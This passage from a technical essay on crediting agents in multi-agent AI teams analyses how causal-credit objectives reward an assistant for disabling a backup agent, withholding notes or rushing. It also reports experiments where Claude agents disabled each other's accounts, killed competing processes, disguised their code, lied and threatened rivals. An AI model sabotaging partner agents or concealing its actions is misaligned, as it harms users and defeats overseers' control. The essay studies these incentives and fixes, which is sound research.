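Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the wrong thing. A model that normally reads a colleague's plan may behave strangely when it finds a blank instead, and the drop in score includes the effect of that behavior. Repeating the comparison doesn't remove the error. Their method, C3, keeps the agent and replaces one of its messages with another it might have written. The rest of the team then finishes the task, and the agent's credit is the difference between the average scores that follow the two messages. With more than two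 alternatives, C3 compares each with the average of the others. C3 requires a log of everything the agents read, so that a program can restart the run from the point where the agent sent the message.

The test of C3 used a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each plan, while the two rival methods, MAGRPO and MAPPO, sampled eight independent runs. Over five training runs per method, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500. MAGRPO, which gives every agent the same score for the whole run, averaged 74.5%, and MAPPO, which trains a separate network to predict the final score, averaged 69.3%.

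This is a much larger gain than Li and colleagues found, but the experiment limited answers to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). On easier school problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points across four tests, compared with 1.17 for MAPPO. Chen and colleagues didn't compare training with removal credit, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from replacing messages instead of removing agents.

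The two kinds of credit also measure different things. Suppose the assistant has no backup and its fixes always work. Removing it would leave the user dissatisfied, so its removal credit is 1. Replacing its fix with another it might have sent would leave her just as satisfied, so its replacement credit is 0. That is harmless in training, because the assistant has nothing to improve, but a company that paid by replacement credit would pay nothing for perfect work. The assistant would also get 0 if it had a perfect backup, so replacement credit doesn't show whether an agent is indispensable or redundant.

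Both kinds of credit are hard to estimate when an agent seldom affects the result. Chen and colleagues split their reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's possible messages in the same order. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a team of two agents but only 0.01 in a chain of ten, mostly because the choice of first message affected the final score much less in the longer chain. Credit for an agent that backs up a reliable one is similarly hard to estimate, because the backup's work seldom changes the outcome.

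### When the rest of the team compensates

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained four agents to write reports on chest X-rays. Three examined the left, right and central regions, and the fourth combined their findings into a final report. In the main version, all four received the same score for that report. In a variant, each regional agent's reward was instead the drop in score when the fourth agent rewrote the report without that region's findings.

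The variant did worse than the shared reward on all seven measures and both sets of X-rays, though usually by a small margin. On a measure of whether the report identifies the right conditions, it scored 0.518 compared with 0.556 on the first set, and 0.478 compared with 0.516 on the second.

Baba and colleagues give an explanation similar to Chen and colleagues' objection. In normal use the fourth agent always has findings for every region, so removing one region's findings puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The change in score then depends partly on how well it handles the gap. For example, if the findings for one lung are removed and the fourth agent correctly guesses that the lung is clear, the regional agent gets no credit for having found the same thing. This is the preemption problem again, with the fourth agent's guess as the backup cause.

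The regional agents hardly duplicate each other. In accuracy on each side of the chest, the left agent scored 0.214 for the left and 0.011 for the right. The experiment therefore shows that removal credit can mislead even among specialists when a later agent can compensate for a missing one. It doesn't test agents that do the same job.

### Shapley credit over time and within a single run

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among the successive actions of one agent. The method replays an episode with some of the actions replaced, keeping the original luck wherever the situation and the action are unchanged. It calculates each action's Shapley value from these replays, so an action that can't influence a random reward gets no credit on average. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that training on these values preserves the best policy. In small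 simulated environments with delayed rewards, a lot of luck or few actions that mattered, the method learned faster than earlier ones, some of which never learned the task.

An agent can duplicate its own work, though these tests were not about redundancy. If the assistant sends the same working fix twice and the baseline is sending nothing, Shapley credit gives each message 1/2, as it would with two agents. During training, however, the method replaces actions with ones the agent's current policy would choose. An assistant that always sends both messages would send them again in every replay, so neither would get any credit.

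Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, address duplicated work more directly. They point out that leave-one-out credit fails when agents' contributions are redundant, and their method does not remove agents. Instead, a language model reads the log of a single run and traces which earlier statements support each part of the output that counts towards the score. The method then works out which groups of agents were sufficient to support that part and divides the credit by the Shapley rule. If two agents independently supply the same sufficient evidence, each gets half the credit.

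An agent that only restates another agent's evidence gets no credit. In the paper's example, agent B supplies a piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E bases the final output on B's original. The groups {B, E} and {B, C, E} would both be sufficient for the output, but the method discards the second group because C is unnecessary. B and E each get half the credit.

The result depends on how the language model reads the log, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct reading. In a team of three agents that answered medical questions, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.814. Jiang and colleagues designed the method to explain finished runs, so these results don't show what agents would learn if the method determined their rewards.

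### When one repair is enough

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that varied a system's redundancy. Four agents each maintain one component, and the system works as long as at least k of the four components work. If k = 4, there is no redundancy, and if k = 1, any one component is enough. The agents share the objective of minimising the total cost of inspections, repairs and system failures.

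The researchers compared a near-optimal central plan with seven algorithms in which agents choose their own actions. In the best of ten training runs for each algorithm, costs exceeded the central plan's by an average of 0.3% without redundancy and 10.3% when one component was enough.

They trace part of the problem to value decomposition, a common way of dividing a team's expected score among its agents. For each agent, the method estimates the value of every possible action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. In one version, VDN, the agents' values add up to the team's value. A more flexible version, QMIX, requires only that the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises.

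Their two-agent example shows what goes wrong. Both components have failed, repairing them costs c₁ and c₂ respectively, and a system failure costs c_f. The table uses c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 and c_f = 20.

| Who repairs | Both repairs needed | One repair enough | VDN's estimate if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −20 | −20 | −15 |
| Agent 2 only | −22 | −2 | −7 |
| Agent 1 only | −21 | −1 | −6 |
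| Both | −3 | −3 | 2 |

When one repair is enough, the best result is −1, with agent 1 making the cheaper repair alone. To fit its estimates, VDN averages the effect of each agent's repair over what the other agent might do:

- Agent 1's repair gains 19 if agent 2 does nothing and loses 1 if agent 2 also repairs, so the average gain is (19 − 1)/2 = 9, or c_f/2 − c₁.
- Agent 2's repair gains 18 if agent 1 does nothing and loses 2 if agent 1 also repairs, so the average gain is (18 − 2)/2 = 8, or c_f/2 − c₂.

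Both agents therefore choose to repair, and the team pays 3 instead of 1. The average gains are also 9 and 8 in the system without redundancy, where both repairs are needed. VDN therefore produces the same actions in both systems, but they are right only when both repairs are needed.

QMIX can't reproduce the one-repair column either. It must rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, but agent 1's repair is worth making only if agent 2 does nothing.

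Bhustali and colleagues conclude that neither method can represent the best joint action, but they prove something weaker. Their proof for VDN assumes that all four outcomes count equally in the fit. If instead the agents choose independently, outcomes count in proportion to how often they occur, and agent 1 repairs with probability p, then agent 2's average gain from repairing is 18(1 − p) − 2p = 18 − 20p, which is negative if p is above 0.9. Agent 2 can therefore learn to do nothing once agent 1 repairs reliably. For QMIX, they prove that it can't match every number in the column, but it could still rank the best action first. Even so, both methods struggled with redundancy in the full simulations. They were practically optimal without it, but when one component was enough, the best runs of VDN and QMIX cost 15.4% and 12.5% more than the central plan.

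### Whether useful backups disappear

In the two-agent example, value decomposition produces too much redundancy. In the full simulations, some runs also produced too little. When the system needed only one working component, the central plan kept two of the four in repair because a backup was worth its cost. The best run of the DCMAC algorithm maintained only the component with the cheapest repairs and cost 6.8% more than the central plan. Some runs of a fully centralised learner also maintained only that component. The best run among the decentralised algorithms kept both of the central plan's components in repair and cost 6.3% more than the plan.

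A useful backup can therefore disappear even when all the agents share a reward. None of these studies trained teams on leave-one-out credit while varying how much the agents duplicated each other, so there is no direct evidence on whether that credit makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because the Solver could often manage without the Thinker. But the Thinker couldn't have replaced the Solver, and accuracy scores don't show whether the Thinker stopped giving useful help.

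A calculation for the help desk suggests that leave-one-out credit discourages backups no more than a shared reward does. As in the earlier example, the assistant's fix works with probability 0.8 and the backup's with probability 0.4, independently. The backup's fix makes a difference only if the assistant's fails, so the backup gets leave-one-out credit on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of tickets. If the penalty for sending a fix is less than 0.08 of a point, the backup learns to keep sending fixes. A shared reward gives the same threshold, because the backup's fix raises the chance of satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88. The backup's Shapley share is 0.24, so under Shapley credit it would keep sending fixes even if the penalty were up to three times what they add.

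The danger is greater when the assistant is very reliable. If its fixes work 99% of the time, the backup's fix makes a difference on only one ticket in 250, but the backup is penalized for attempting a fix on every ticket. A short training run might include no ticket where the backup helps. If the assistant never fails during training, even a tiny penalty teaches the backup to stop, whether its reward is shared or leave-one-out. Its Shapley share would still be 0.2, so Shapley credit would preserve a backup needed only in rare emergencies, but also one that is never needed.

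A designer who wants to keep the backup without giving it too much credit can make the assistant fail more often in training. If she switches off the 99% reliable assistant for a random tenth of the training tickets, the backup's average leave-one-out credit rises from 0.004 to about 0.044.

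## When being the cause pays for disabling backups

A useful backup can disappear because it receives too little reward to keep working, or because another agent gains by switching it off. Under several of the tests for causation, a working backup lowers the assistant's score, so an assistant that maximises its score has a reason to disable it.

Suppose the assistant's fix works with probability 0.9 and the backup's with probability 0.8, independently, and both agents send a fix for every ticket. Before work starts, the assistant can disable the backup without penalty. If it leaves the backup on, the user is satisfied unless both fixes fail, so the probability that she is satisfied is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. If it disables the backup, the probability falls to 0.90. An outcome objective therefore gives the assistant a reason to leave the backup on.

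### What the assistant earns with and without a backup

Under a causal objective, the assistant earns credit only when its own fix is a cause of the user's satisfaction. With the backup on, there are three ways in which the user can end up satisfied:

- Only the assistant's fix works: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Both fixes work: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Only the backup's fix works: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Every test gives the assistant a full point when only its own fix works and nothing when only the backup's does. The tests differ in how much credit they give when both fixes work, which has probability 0.72. If s is the assistant's average credit in that case, its expected score with the backup on is 0.18 + 0.72s. With the backup off, its expected score is 0.90 under every test, because its fix is then a but-for cause whenever it works.

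The evaluator computes these scores by asking what would have happened if the assistant hadn't sent its fix, with the backup left in whatever state the assistant put it. Testing all of the assistant's actions together would give different scores.

Under the but-for test, s is 0. If the two fixes take effect together, s is also 0 under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition when the objective rewards only causes, but s is 1 when the objective also rewards parts of causes. In the same case, s is 1 under the original definition.

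The result is different if the fixes arrive one after the other. Halpern notes that a model can let the context determine whose rock hits the bottle first, without affecting the analysis. The help desk's model can do the same, so the assistant's fix is a cause when it arrives first but not when it arrives second. If each agent is first in half the cases where both fixes work, s is 1/2. For simultaneous fixes, s is also 1/2 under the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value, which give the assistant half a point every time instead of a full point half the time.

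| How the assistant earns its score | Backup on | Backup off | Gain from disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome objective | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| But-for test | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Modified definition, simultaneous fixes, causes only | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Modified definition, simultaneous fixes, parts of causes count | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Original definition, simultaneous fixes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
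| Modified definition, race | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Degree of responsibility or Shapley value | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The incentive to disable the backup is strongest under the test that designers are most likely to try first. It disappears in the two rows where the assistant's credit doesn't depend on whether the backup's fix also worked. But those rows cover only fixes that take effect at the same moment, which real fixes rarely do. A late fix isn't a cause under any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions, so even if a designer chose the original definition to protect the backup, the assistant would still gain 0.36 by disabling it in a race.

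### Good backups are the most tempting to disable

If the assistant's fix works with probability p and the backup's with probability q, disabling the backup changes two things:

- The assistant's score rises by pq(1 − s).
- The user's chance of satisfaction falls by q(1 − p).

Both amounts grow with q, so the assistant gains most by disabling the backups whose loss harms users most. Under the but-for test, it gains 0.36 by disabling a backup that works 40% of the time and 0.72 by disabling one that works 80% of the time. Making the assistant more reliable reduces the harm to users but increases its gain from disabling a backup.

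A designer can't remove this incentive by dividing the credit differently if she also wants to award exactly one point per satisfied user. When both fixes work, the two agents' credits then add up to 1, so at least one agent gets less than the full point it would get if the other were missing. The tests that remove the incentive do so by giving both agents a full point when both fixes work. Under the original definition with simultaneous fixes, the company expects to award 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 points for an expected 0.98 satisfied users. Under the Shapley value, it expects to award 0.54 points to the assistant and 0.44 to the backup, for a total of 0.98.

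If the penalty for disabling the backup is c points, the assistant disables it only when it gains more than c by doing so. A penalty of 0.5 would protect the backup under the Shapley value, while the but-for test would require at least 0.72. A penalty equal to the harm to users, 0.08, would be too small in both cases.

The two agents might share a computer, so that the assistant uses slightly fewer resources when the backup is off. Under an outcome objective, the assistant disables the backup only if this saving is worth more than 0.08 of a point. Under the original definition with simultaneous fixes, the assistant scores 0.90 with or without the backup, so it has no reason to keep the backup and will disable it for any saving.

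### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general method for finding variables that an agent has a reason to influence. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and the other variables in its environment, with arrows for causal influence. On the help desk, let D be the decision whether to disable the backup, O the backup's state (on or off), S the user's satisfaction, C the assistant's credit as a cause, and U its reward. The diagrams contain these paths:

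- Outcome objective: D → O → S → U
- Causal objective: D → O → C → U

The arrow from O to C is there because the backup's state can affect how much credit the assistant's fix receives.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision affects its expected reward by way of X. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent made a different decision, d. The incentive exists if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, some d satisfies this condition:

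expected U with X set to X_d ≠ expected U

Everything except X and what X affects still follows the agent's actual decision. In a blog post on the same idea, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the reward.

Under the but-for test, the optimal decision is to disable the backup, which gives an expected reward of 0.90. If the assistant still made that decision but the backup's state were what the opposite decision would have produced, the backup would be on and the expected reward would be 0.18. The two values differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the backup's state.

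Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision to the reward through X, and that wherever there is such a path, some set of equations produces the incentive. A designer can therefore spot the danger before she knows any probabilities. But the diagram alone can't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, or its direction. The outcome objective has a path through O too, and 0.98 differs from 0.90, so it also creates an instrumental control incentive, but to keep the backup on. Under the original definition with simultaneous fixes, the reward is 0.90 either way, so there is no incentive even if the designer draws the path.

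An older concept, the value of control, separates the two objectives better. A variable has value of control if being able to decide how it behaves would let the agent score higher. If the backup is on and the assistant can't yet touch it, gaining a switch for it would add nothing to the assistant's score under the outcome objective, because leaving the backup on already gives the better result. The switch would add 0.72 of a point under the but-for test, and 0.36 in a race or under the Shapley value.

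A variable can have value of control without an instrumental control incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it has no way to bring that about. Similarly, denying an assistant access to the backup removes the arrow from D to O, and with it the instrumental control incentive, but the assistant still has a reason to obtain access if it can.

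None of this shows that a particular assistant will disable a backup, or what its reason would be if it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act (2024)* distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what would benefit or harm an optimal policy, from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. For example, an assistant might switch off the backup only to free memory and still receive the extra credit.

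The analysis also assumes that the backup doesn't adapt, which Everitt and colleagues warn can be a poor assumption when there are several agents. Under the but-for test, the backup earns 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with the assistant on and 0.80 with it off. It would therefore gain 0.72 by disabling the assistant, exactly as much as the assistant would gain by disabling the backup. If each agent can switch the other off, neither can lose by doing so. An agent earns more by disabling a partner that has left it running, and earns nothing either way if its partner has already disabled it. If both act at the same moment, neither agent is left to help the user.

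### Whether Shapley credit discourages sabotage

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train teams of language models on Shapley credit, which they claim prevents this kind of competition. They argue that sabotaging other agents lowers the value of the coalitions and leaves less credit to divide, so the saboteur's own share doesn't increase.

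The simplest redundant team is a counterexample. Let S = A ∨ B, and let both fixes always work. With two agents, the assistant's Shapley value is

½ × v(assistant) + ½ × [v(both) − v(backup)].

| | Backup on | Backup disabled |
|---|---|---|
| v(assistant) | 1 | 1 |
| v(backup) | 1 | 0 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant's share | 1/2 | 1 |

Sabotage lowers the value of a coalition, as Yang and colleagues expect, but the only coalition affected is the backup working alone. The formula subtracts that coalition's value when calculating the assistant's share, so the assistant's share doubles while the total to divide stays at 1.

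The argument is sound for teams whose members need each other. Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a Planner that proposes steps for analysing data, a Database agent that runs the queries and an Analyst that interprets the results. If all three are necessary, an agent that disables another reduces the total to 0 and loses its own share. In a team of an assistant and a backup, sabotage increases the assistant's share if it reduces the backup's solo value, v(backup), by more than it reduces v(assistant) and v(both) combined. In the example with uncertain fixes, disabling the backup reduces v(backup) by 0.80 and v(both) by only 0.08. The assistant gains half the difference, which is the 0.36 in the table of scores.

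However, this assumes that v(backup) is 0 once the assistant has disabled the backup, and the paper's procedure can give a different value. To value a coalition, Yang and colleagues replay the log of the run up to the first message from an agent outside the coalition. From then on, the excluded agent follows a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing, while the others write new messages. If the assistant disabled the backup during the run, a replay without the assistant also leaves out the sabotage. The backup then solves the problem, so v(backup) is still 1 and the assistant's share stays at 1/2.

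With uncertain fixes, sabotage would even lower the assistant's average share under the same replay, from 0.54 with the backup left on to ½ × 0.90 + ½ × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.50. The 0.04 difference comes from the 8% of tickets on which the assistant fails and the disabled backup would have succeeded. On those tickets, the assistant's Shapley value is −1/2.

But Yang and colleagues use Shapley credit only for successful runs, so those tickets don't count and the assistant averages 0.54 whether or not it disables the backup. For a failed run, they look for the earliest message that took the run off track. This method might not pick out the disabling of the backup, because the assistant could still have solved the problem afterwards. It would probably pick out the assistant's bad fix instead.

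Their claim that sabotage doesn't increase an agent's share therefore holds if the replay undoes the sabotage. It fails if the assistant disabled the backup on an earlier ticket or changed a permission that the replay doesn't restore. In either case, v(backup) is 0 in the replay, and the assistant gets the full 0.90.

The method then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels each message by whether it advances the agent's own marginal contribution, which is not the same as helping the team. Disabling a redundant backup advances the assistant's marginal contribution, so a judge that followed this definition could label it favorably. Whatever the labels, they only move credit between the agent's own messages and never change its total.

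Yang and colleagues recognise that an agent might suppress others to inflate its credit, and they present their safeguards as a way to reduce that risk. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### Rushing, withholding and keeping the ticket

An assistant that can't disable the backup can still try to make it matter less, for example by fixing the problem before the backup does. If the assistant could always do this without working less carefully, it would earn 0.90 with the backup on. Users would get faster fixes, and the assistant would gain nothing by disabling the backup.

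Working faster usually has a drawback, though. If the assistant skips its checks, it may always arrive first but succeed only 60% of the time. In the race, its score then rises from 0.54 to 0.60, while the user's chance of satisfaction falls from 0.98 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. The assistant would skip the checks as long as its fix still worked more than 54% of the time.

This incentive disappears if each agent gets half a point whenever both fixes work, regardless of which arrives first. An assistant that rushed would then earn 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.54. The assistant would still gain 0.36 by disabling the backup.

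Withholding information is harder to prevent. Suppose the backup's fix works with probability 0.8 if the assistant shares its notes on the ticket, and with probability 0.3 if it doesn't.

| | Notes shared | Notes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Assistant's but-for score | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Assistant's score in a race or under the Shapley value | 0.54 | 0.765 |

This has the same effect as replacing the backup with a worse one, and the assistant doesn't need special permissions to do it. It also doesn't leave the kind of log entry that disabling an account does.

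The assistant may also keep tickets that it should pass on. Suppose it can solve a problem with probability 0.3, a specialist can solve it with probability 0.8, and only one of them can work on the ticket. If the objective rewards only the assistant's own fixes, its expected score is 0.3 for keeping the ticket and 0 for handing it over. If the objective also rewards handovers, measured against doing nothing, the expected score for handing it over rises to 0.8. The assistant then has the right incentive, but the company may pay both agents for one satisfied user.

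### Evidence from trained agents

It is hard to find an experiment in which agents trained on credit hindered a redundant partner. Some of the training studies described earlier rewarded agents for their own contributions, but none tested whether an agent would switch a partner off.

The closest evidence concerns agents with conflicting goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes, and some disguised their own code as another agent's.

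Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent had first locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

These agents weren't competing for credit, and they weren't redundant, because the software could end up in only one language. The experiment shows that some current models will disable other agents that block their task, but not that they would treat a helpful backup as an obstacle just because it lowered their score. Under the but-for test, however, the assistant loses its point when a colleague succeeds, so the objective itself creates a conflict between two agents trying to help the same user.

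There is also some evidence that training can make agents more hostile. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. However, the agents in that simulation were competing rather than working together on a shared task.

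Anderson also considers teams in which agents are rewarded more if a judge decides they contributed more. He expects this to encourage free-riding and deceptive claims of credit, and to lead agents to hide their work so others can't take credit for it. For example, research agents that can read each other's code might obscure their own contributions. He doubts that adding another model to watch for such behaviour would solve the problem, because agents still rewarded for it would learn to do it less visibly. These are predictions, and he reports no case of a team trained this way.

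Even if an assistant did withhold information, a designer might struggle to tell why. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and split the facts among the agents so that the better option was clear only if they pooled what they knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These agents had no reason to keep anything from each other. So if a help desk's backup never received the assistant's notes, that would be weak evidence that the assistant was protecting its credit.

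## Rewriting the objective so that being the cause does not pay by itself

A designer can remove the assistant's incentive to disable its backup by dropping the word "cause" from the objective, or by still rewarding the assistant's own contribution but calculating it differently. We can compare these options using the same help desk, with an assistant whose fixes work with probability 0.9 and a backup whose fixes work with probability 0.8.

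### Paying for satisfaction, whoever produced it

An outcome objective gives the assistant 0.98 points per ticket with the backup on and 0.90 with it off, so the assistant leaves the backup on. But the designer loses what she wanted from the causal wording, because an assistant that sends nothing still earns 0.80 points per ticket for the backup's work.

This damages the assistant's incentives less than one might expect. Its own fix raises its score from 0.80 to 0.98, so it has a reason to send one whenever the penalty for sending is below 0.18. It gets the 0.80 whether or not it sends a fix, so the 0.80 doesn't affect that choice. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) bases a learning method on the same fact. Choosing an action requires only the differences between the consequences of the available actions, so the model learns those differences and leaves out whatever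 would happen in any case.

The protection for the backup is weak if the assistant is very good. When the assistant's fixes work 99.9% of the time, disabling the backup lowers its score by only 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, and a tiny saving in memory would outweigh that. The designer can then forbid the assistant to touch the backup and penalise breaches separately. *RLVP* (2026) tests combining an outcome reward with a separate penalty, on tasks with rules that don't affect success, such as reading something before changing it or not repeating a request that was just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every episode. With a separate penalty for forbidden steps, almost all episodes were free of violations and the success rate stayed high. However, the designer has to think of each rule beforehand, and a rule against disabling the backup doesn't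 stop the assistant from withholding its notes.

### Comparing the assistant's whole conduct with doing nothing

The scores that favoured sabotage came from asking what would have happened without the assistant's fix, with the backup left however the assistant had put it. The designer can ask instead what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing at all, which includes not disabling anything. Let S be the user's actual satisfaction and S₀ her satisfaction if the assistant had done nothing. Two scores are possible:

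- But-for score: 1 if S = 1 and S₀ = 0, otherwise 0
- Signed difference: S − S₀

The table gives both scores for each combination of fixes that work, or would have worked if the backup had been on.

| Fixes that work | Probability | S₀ | But-for, backup on | But-for, backup off | Signed, backup on | Signed, backup off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's only | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
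| Backup's only | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Under the but-for score, the assistant no longer gains anything by disabling the backup, but it doesn't lose anything either. When its own fix fails and the disabled backup would have succeeded, it gets 0, the same as for a ticket that nobody could have solved. Any small saving from switching the backup off would therefore give it a reason to do so.

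The signed difference also counts the cases that the assistant made worse, at minus one point each. Disabling the backup now lowers the score by 0.08, which equals both the harm to users and the assistant's loss under the outcome objective. As with leave-one-out credit measured against doing nothing, the assistant can't change the term that the designer subtracts, so the designer gets the incentives of the outcome objective without crediting the assistant for the backup's work.

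The assistant's other tricks also stop raising its score. If it skips its checks to arrive first, and its fixes then work only 60% of the time, users are satisfied with probability 0.92 and its signed score falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Withholding notes used to raise its but-for score from 0.18 to 0.63. The signed score instead compares the outcome with what would happen if the assistant did nothing, in which case it would write no notes. Without notes the backup's fix works with probability 0.3, so S₀ averages 0.30 on those tickets. The assistant therefore scores 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 if it shares its notes, compared with 0.93 − 0.30 = 0.63 if it withholds them.

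A subtraction of this kind can also help training. *Look Back* (2026) uses predictions of what would have happened under other actions to separate an action's effect from luck. The learning signal is unbiased if the predictions are exact, and otherwise its bias is bounded by the model's error. This method would be harder to apply at the help desk, which seldom learns whether the backup would have solved a problem the assistant already fixed.

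### Users who end up worse off

An assistant that disables its backup still has a positive signed score of 0.10. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, would classify it as beneficial. They count performance as detrimental only if it falls below the baseline value, which is the value attained without any agent, because a result that falls short of the best possible can still be an improvement. Here, 0.90 is below the best possible 0.98 but above the baseline of 0.80. A catastrophe requires much more than a loss. They compare the loss with the drop from baseline value to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, so a robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but far from catastrophic.

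An action that is better on average can still be worse for some people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the share of such people the action's harm rate. With the backup off, the assistant helps 18% of all users, who would otherwise have been dissatisfied, and harms 8%, who would otherwise have been satisfied. A designer who thinks harming a user is worse than failing to help one can subtract more than one point for each harm. At two points per harm, the assistant's score with the backup off is 0.18 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.02.

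It is hard to find out who was harmed. Suppose the company runs the assistant on randomly chosen desks and finds that 90% of users are satisfied at desks with the assistant and 80% at desks without it. The average signed difference is 0.10, but that doesn't show how many users the assistant harmed. It may have harmed nobody, or all of the 10% who are dissatisfied at desks with the assistant might have been satisfied without it, so the share it helped could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) draws this distinction for medical treatments. Whether a treatment makes some people worse off depends on the joint distribution of their outcomes with and without it, and separate results for the two groups give only bounds on that. The paper's alternative, interventionist harm, doesn't need the joint distribution.

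This favours the plain signed difference. A trial can estimate its average without anyone deciding what caused a particular user's satisfaction, whereas the but-for score requires that decision. The desks without the assistant need backups that the assistant can't reach. If all the desks share one backup and the assistant disables it, the comparison figure falls to zero and the assistant appears to have contributed 0.90.

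### Ignoring effects that run through the backup

A designer who still wants to reward being the cause can remove the backup's state from the calculation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide a situation into a robust part, which the agent may influence freely, and a delicate part, which it shouldn't use as a means to an end. They then score an action only for the effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

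In their definition, Z stands for the delicate variables, ā for a default action, and Z_ā for the values Z would have taken after the default. The designer also fixes an assumption π about what the agent will do later. Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective for an action a is

U(a, π, with Z = Z_ā).

The evaluator computes the agent's reward as if the agent had taken action a but the delicate variables had developed as they would have after ā. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained to maximise this reward has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because no path leads from its decision to its reward through Z.

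In the help desk example, the delicate variable is the backup's state, and the default is to leave it alone. The evaluator calculates the assistant's credit as if the backup were on, whatever the assistant does.

| Objective | Ordinary score, backup on | Ordinary score, backup off | Path-specific score, on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test of the fix | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Race, or Shapley value | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
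| Outcome objective | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The company can therefore keep a rule that splits one point between the agents and still remove the reward for sabotage. But cutting the path also makes the assistant indifferent to whether the backup is on. This is a loss under the outcome objective, which gave the assistant a good reason to protect the backup.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short route. When the person's position is treated as delicate and held at "on the path", the short route is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.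 Likewise, an assistant trained this way would respond to a backup that had broken down by itself.

Removing the incentive to change a delicate variable doesn't guarantee that the variable stays the same. In a simulated news recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The assistant might similarly use up memory the backup needs while pursuing something else. The designer also has to list every delicate variable. If she lists only whether the backup is on, the assistant can still raise its but-for score to 0.63 by withholding its notes. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects, so she needs a simulation or further assumptions.

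*MONA* (2025) applies the same theorem to paths through time. Its training method gives an agent control incentives over the state and rewards that directly follow an action, but not over later states and rewards. An assistant trained this way has no incentive to disable the backup now to earn reward on next week's tickets. It could still disable the backup to earn reward on the current ticket, or because the overseer, whose approval is part of its reward, approved of doing so.

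### Baselines and their faults

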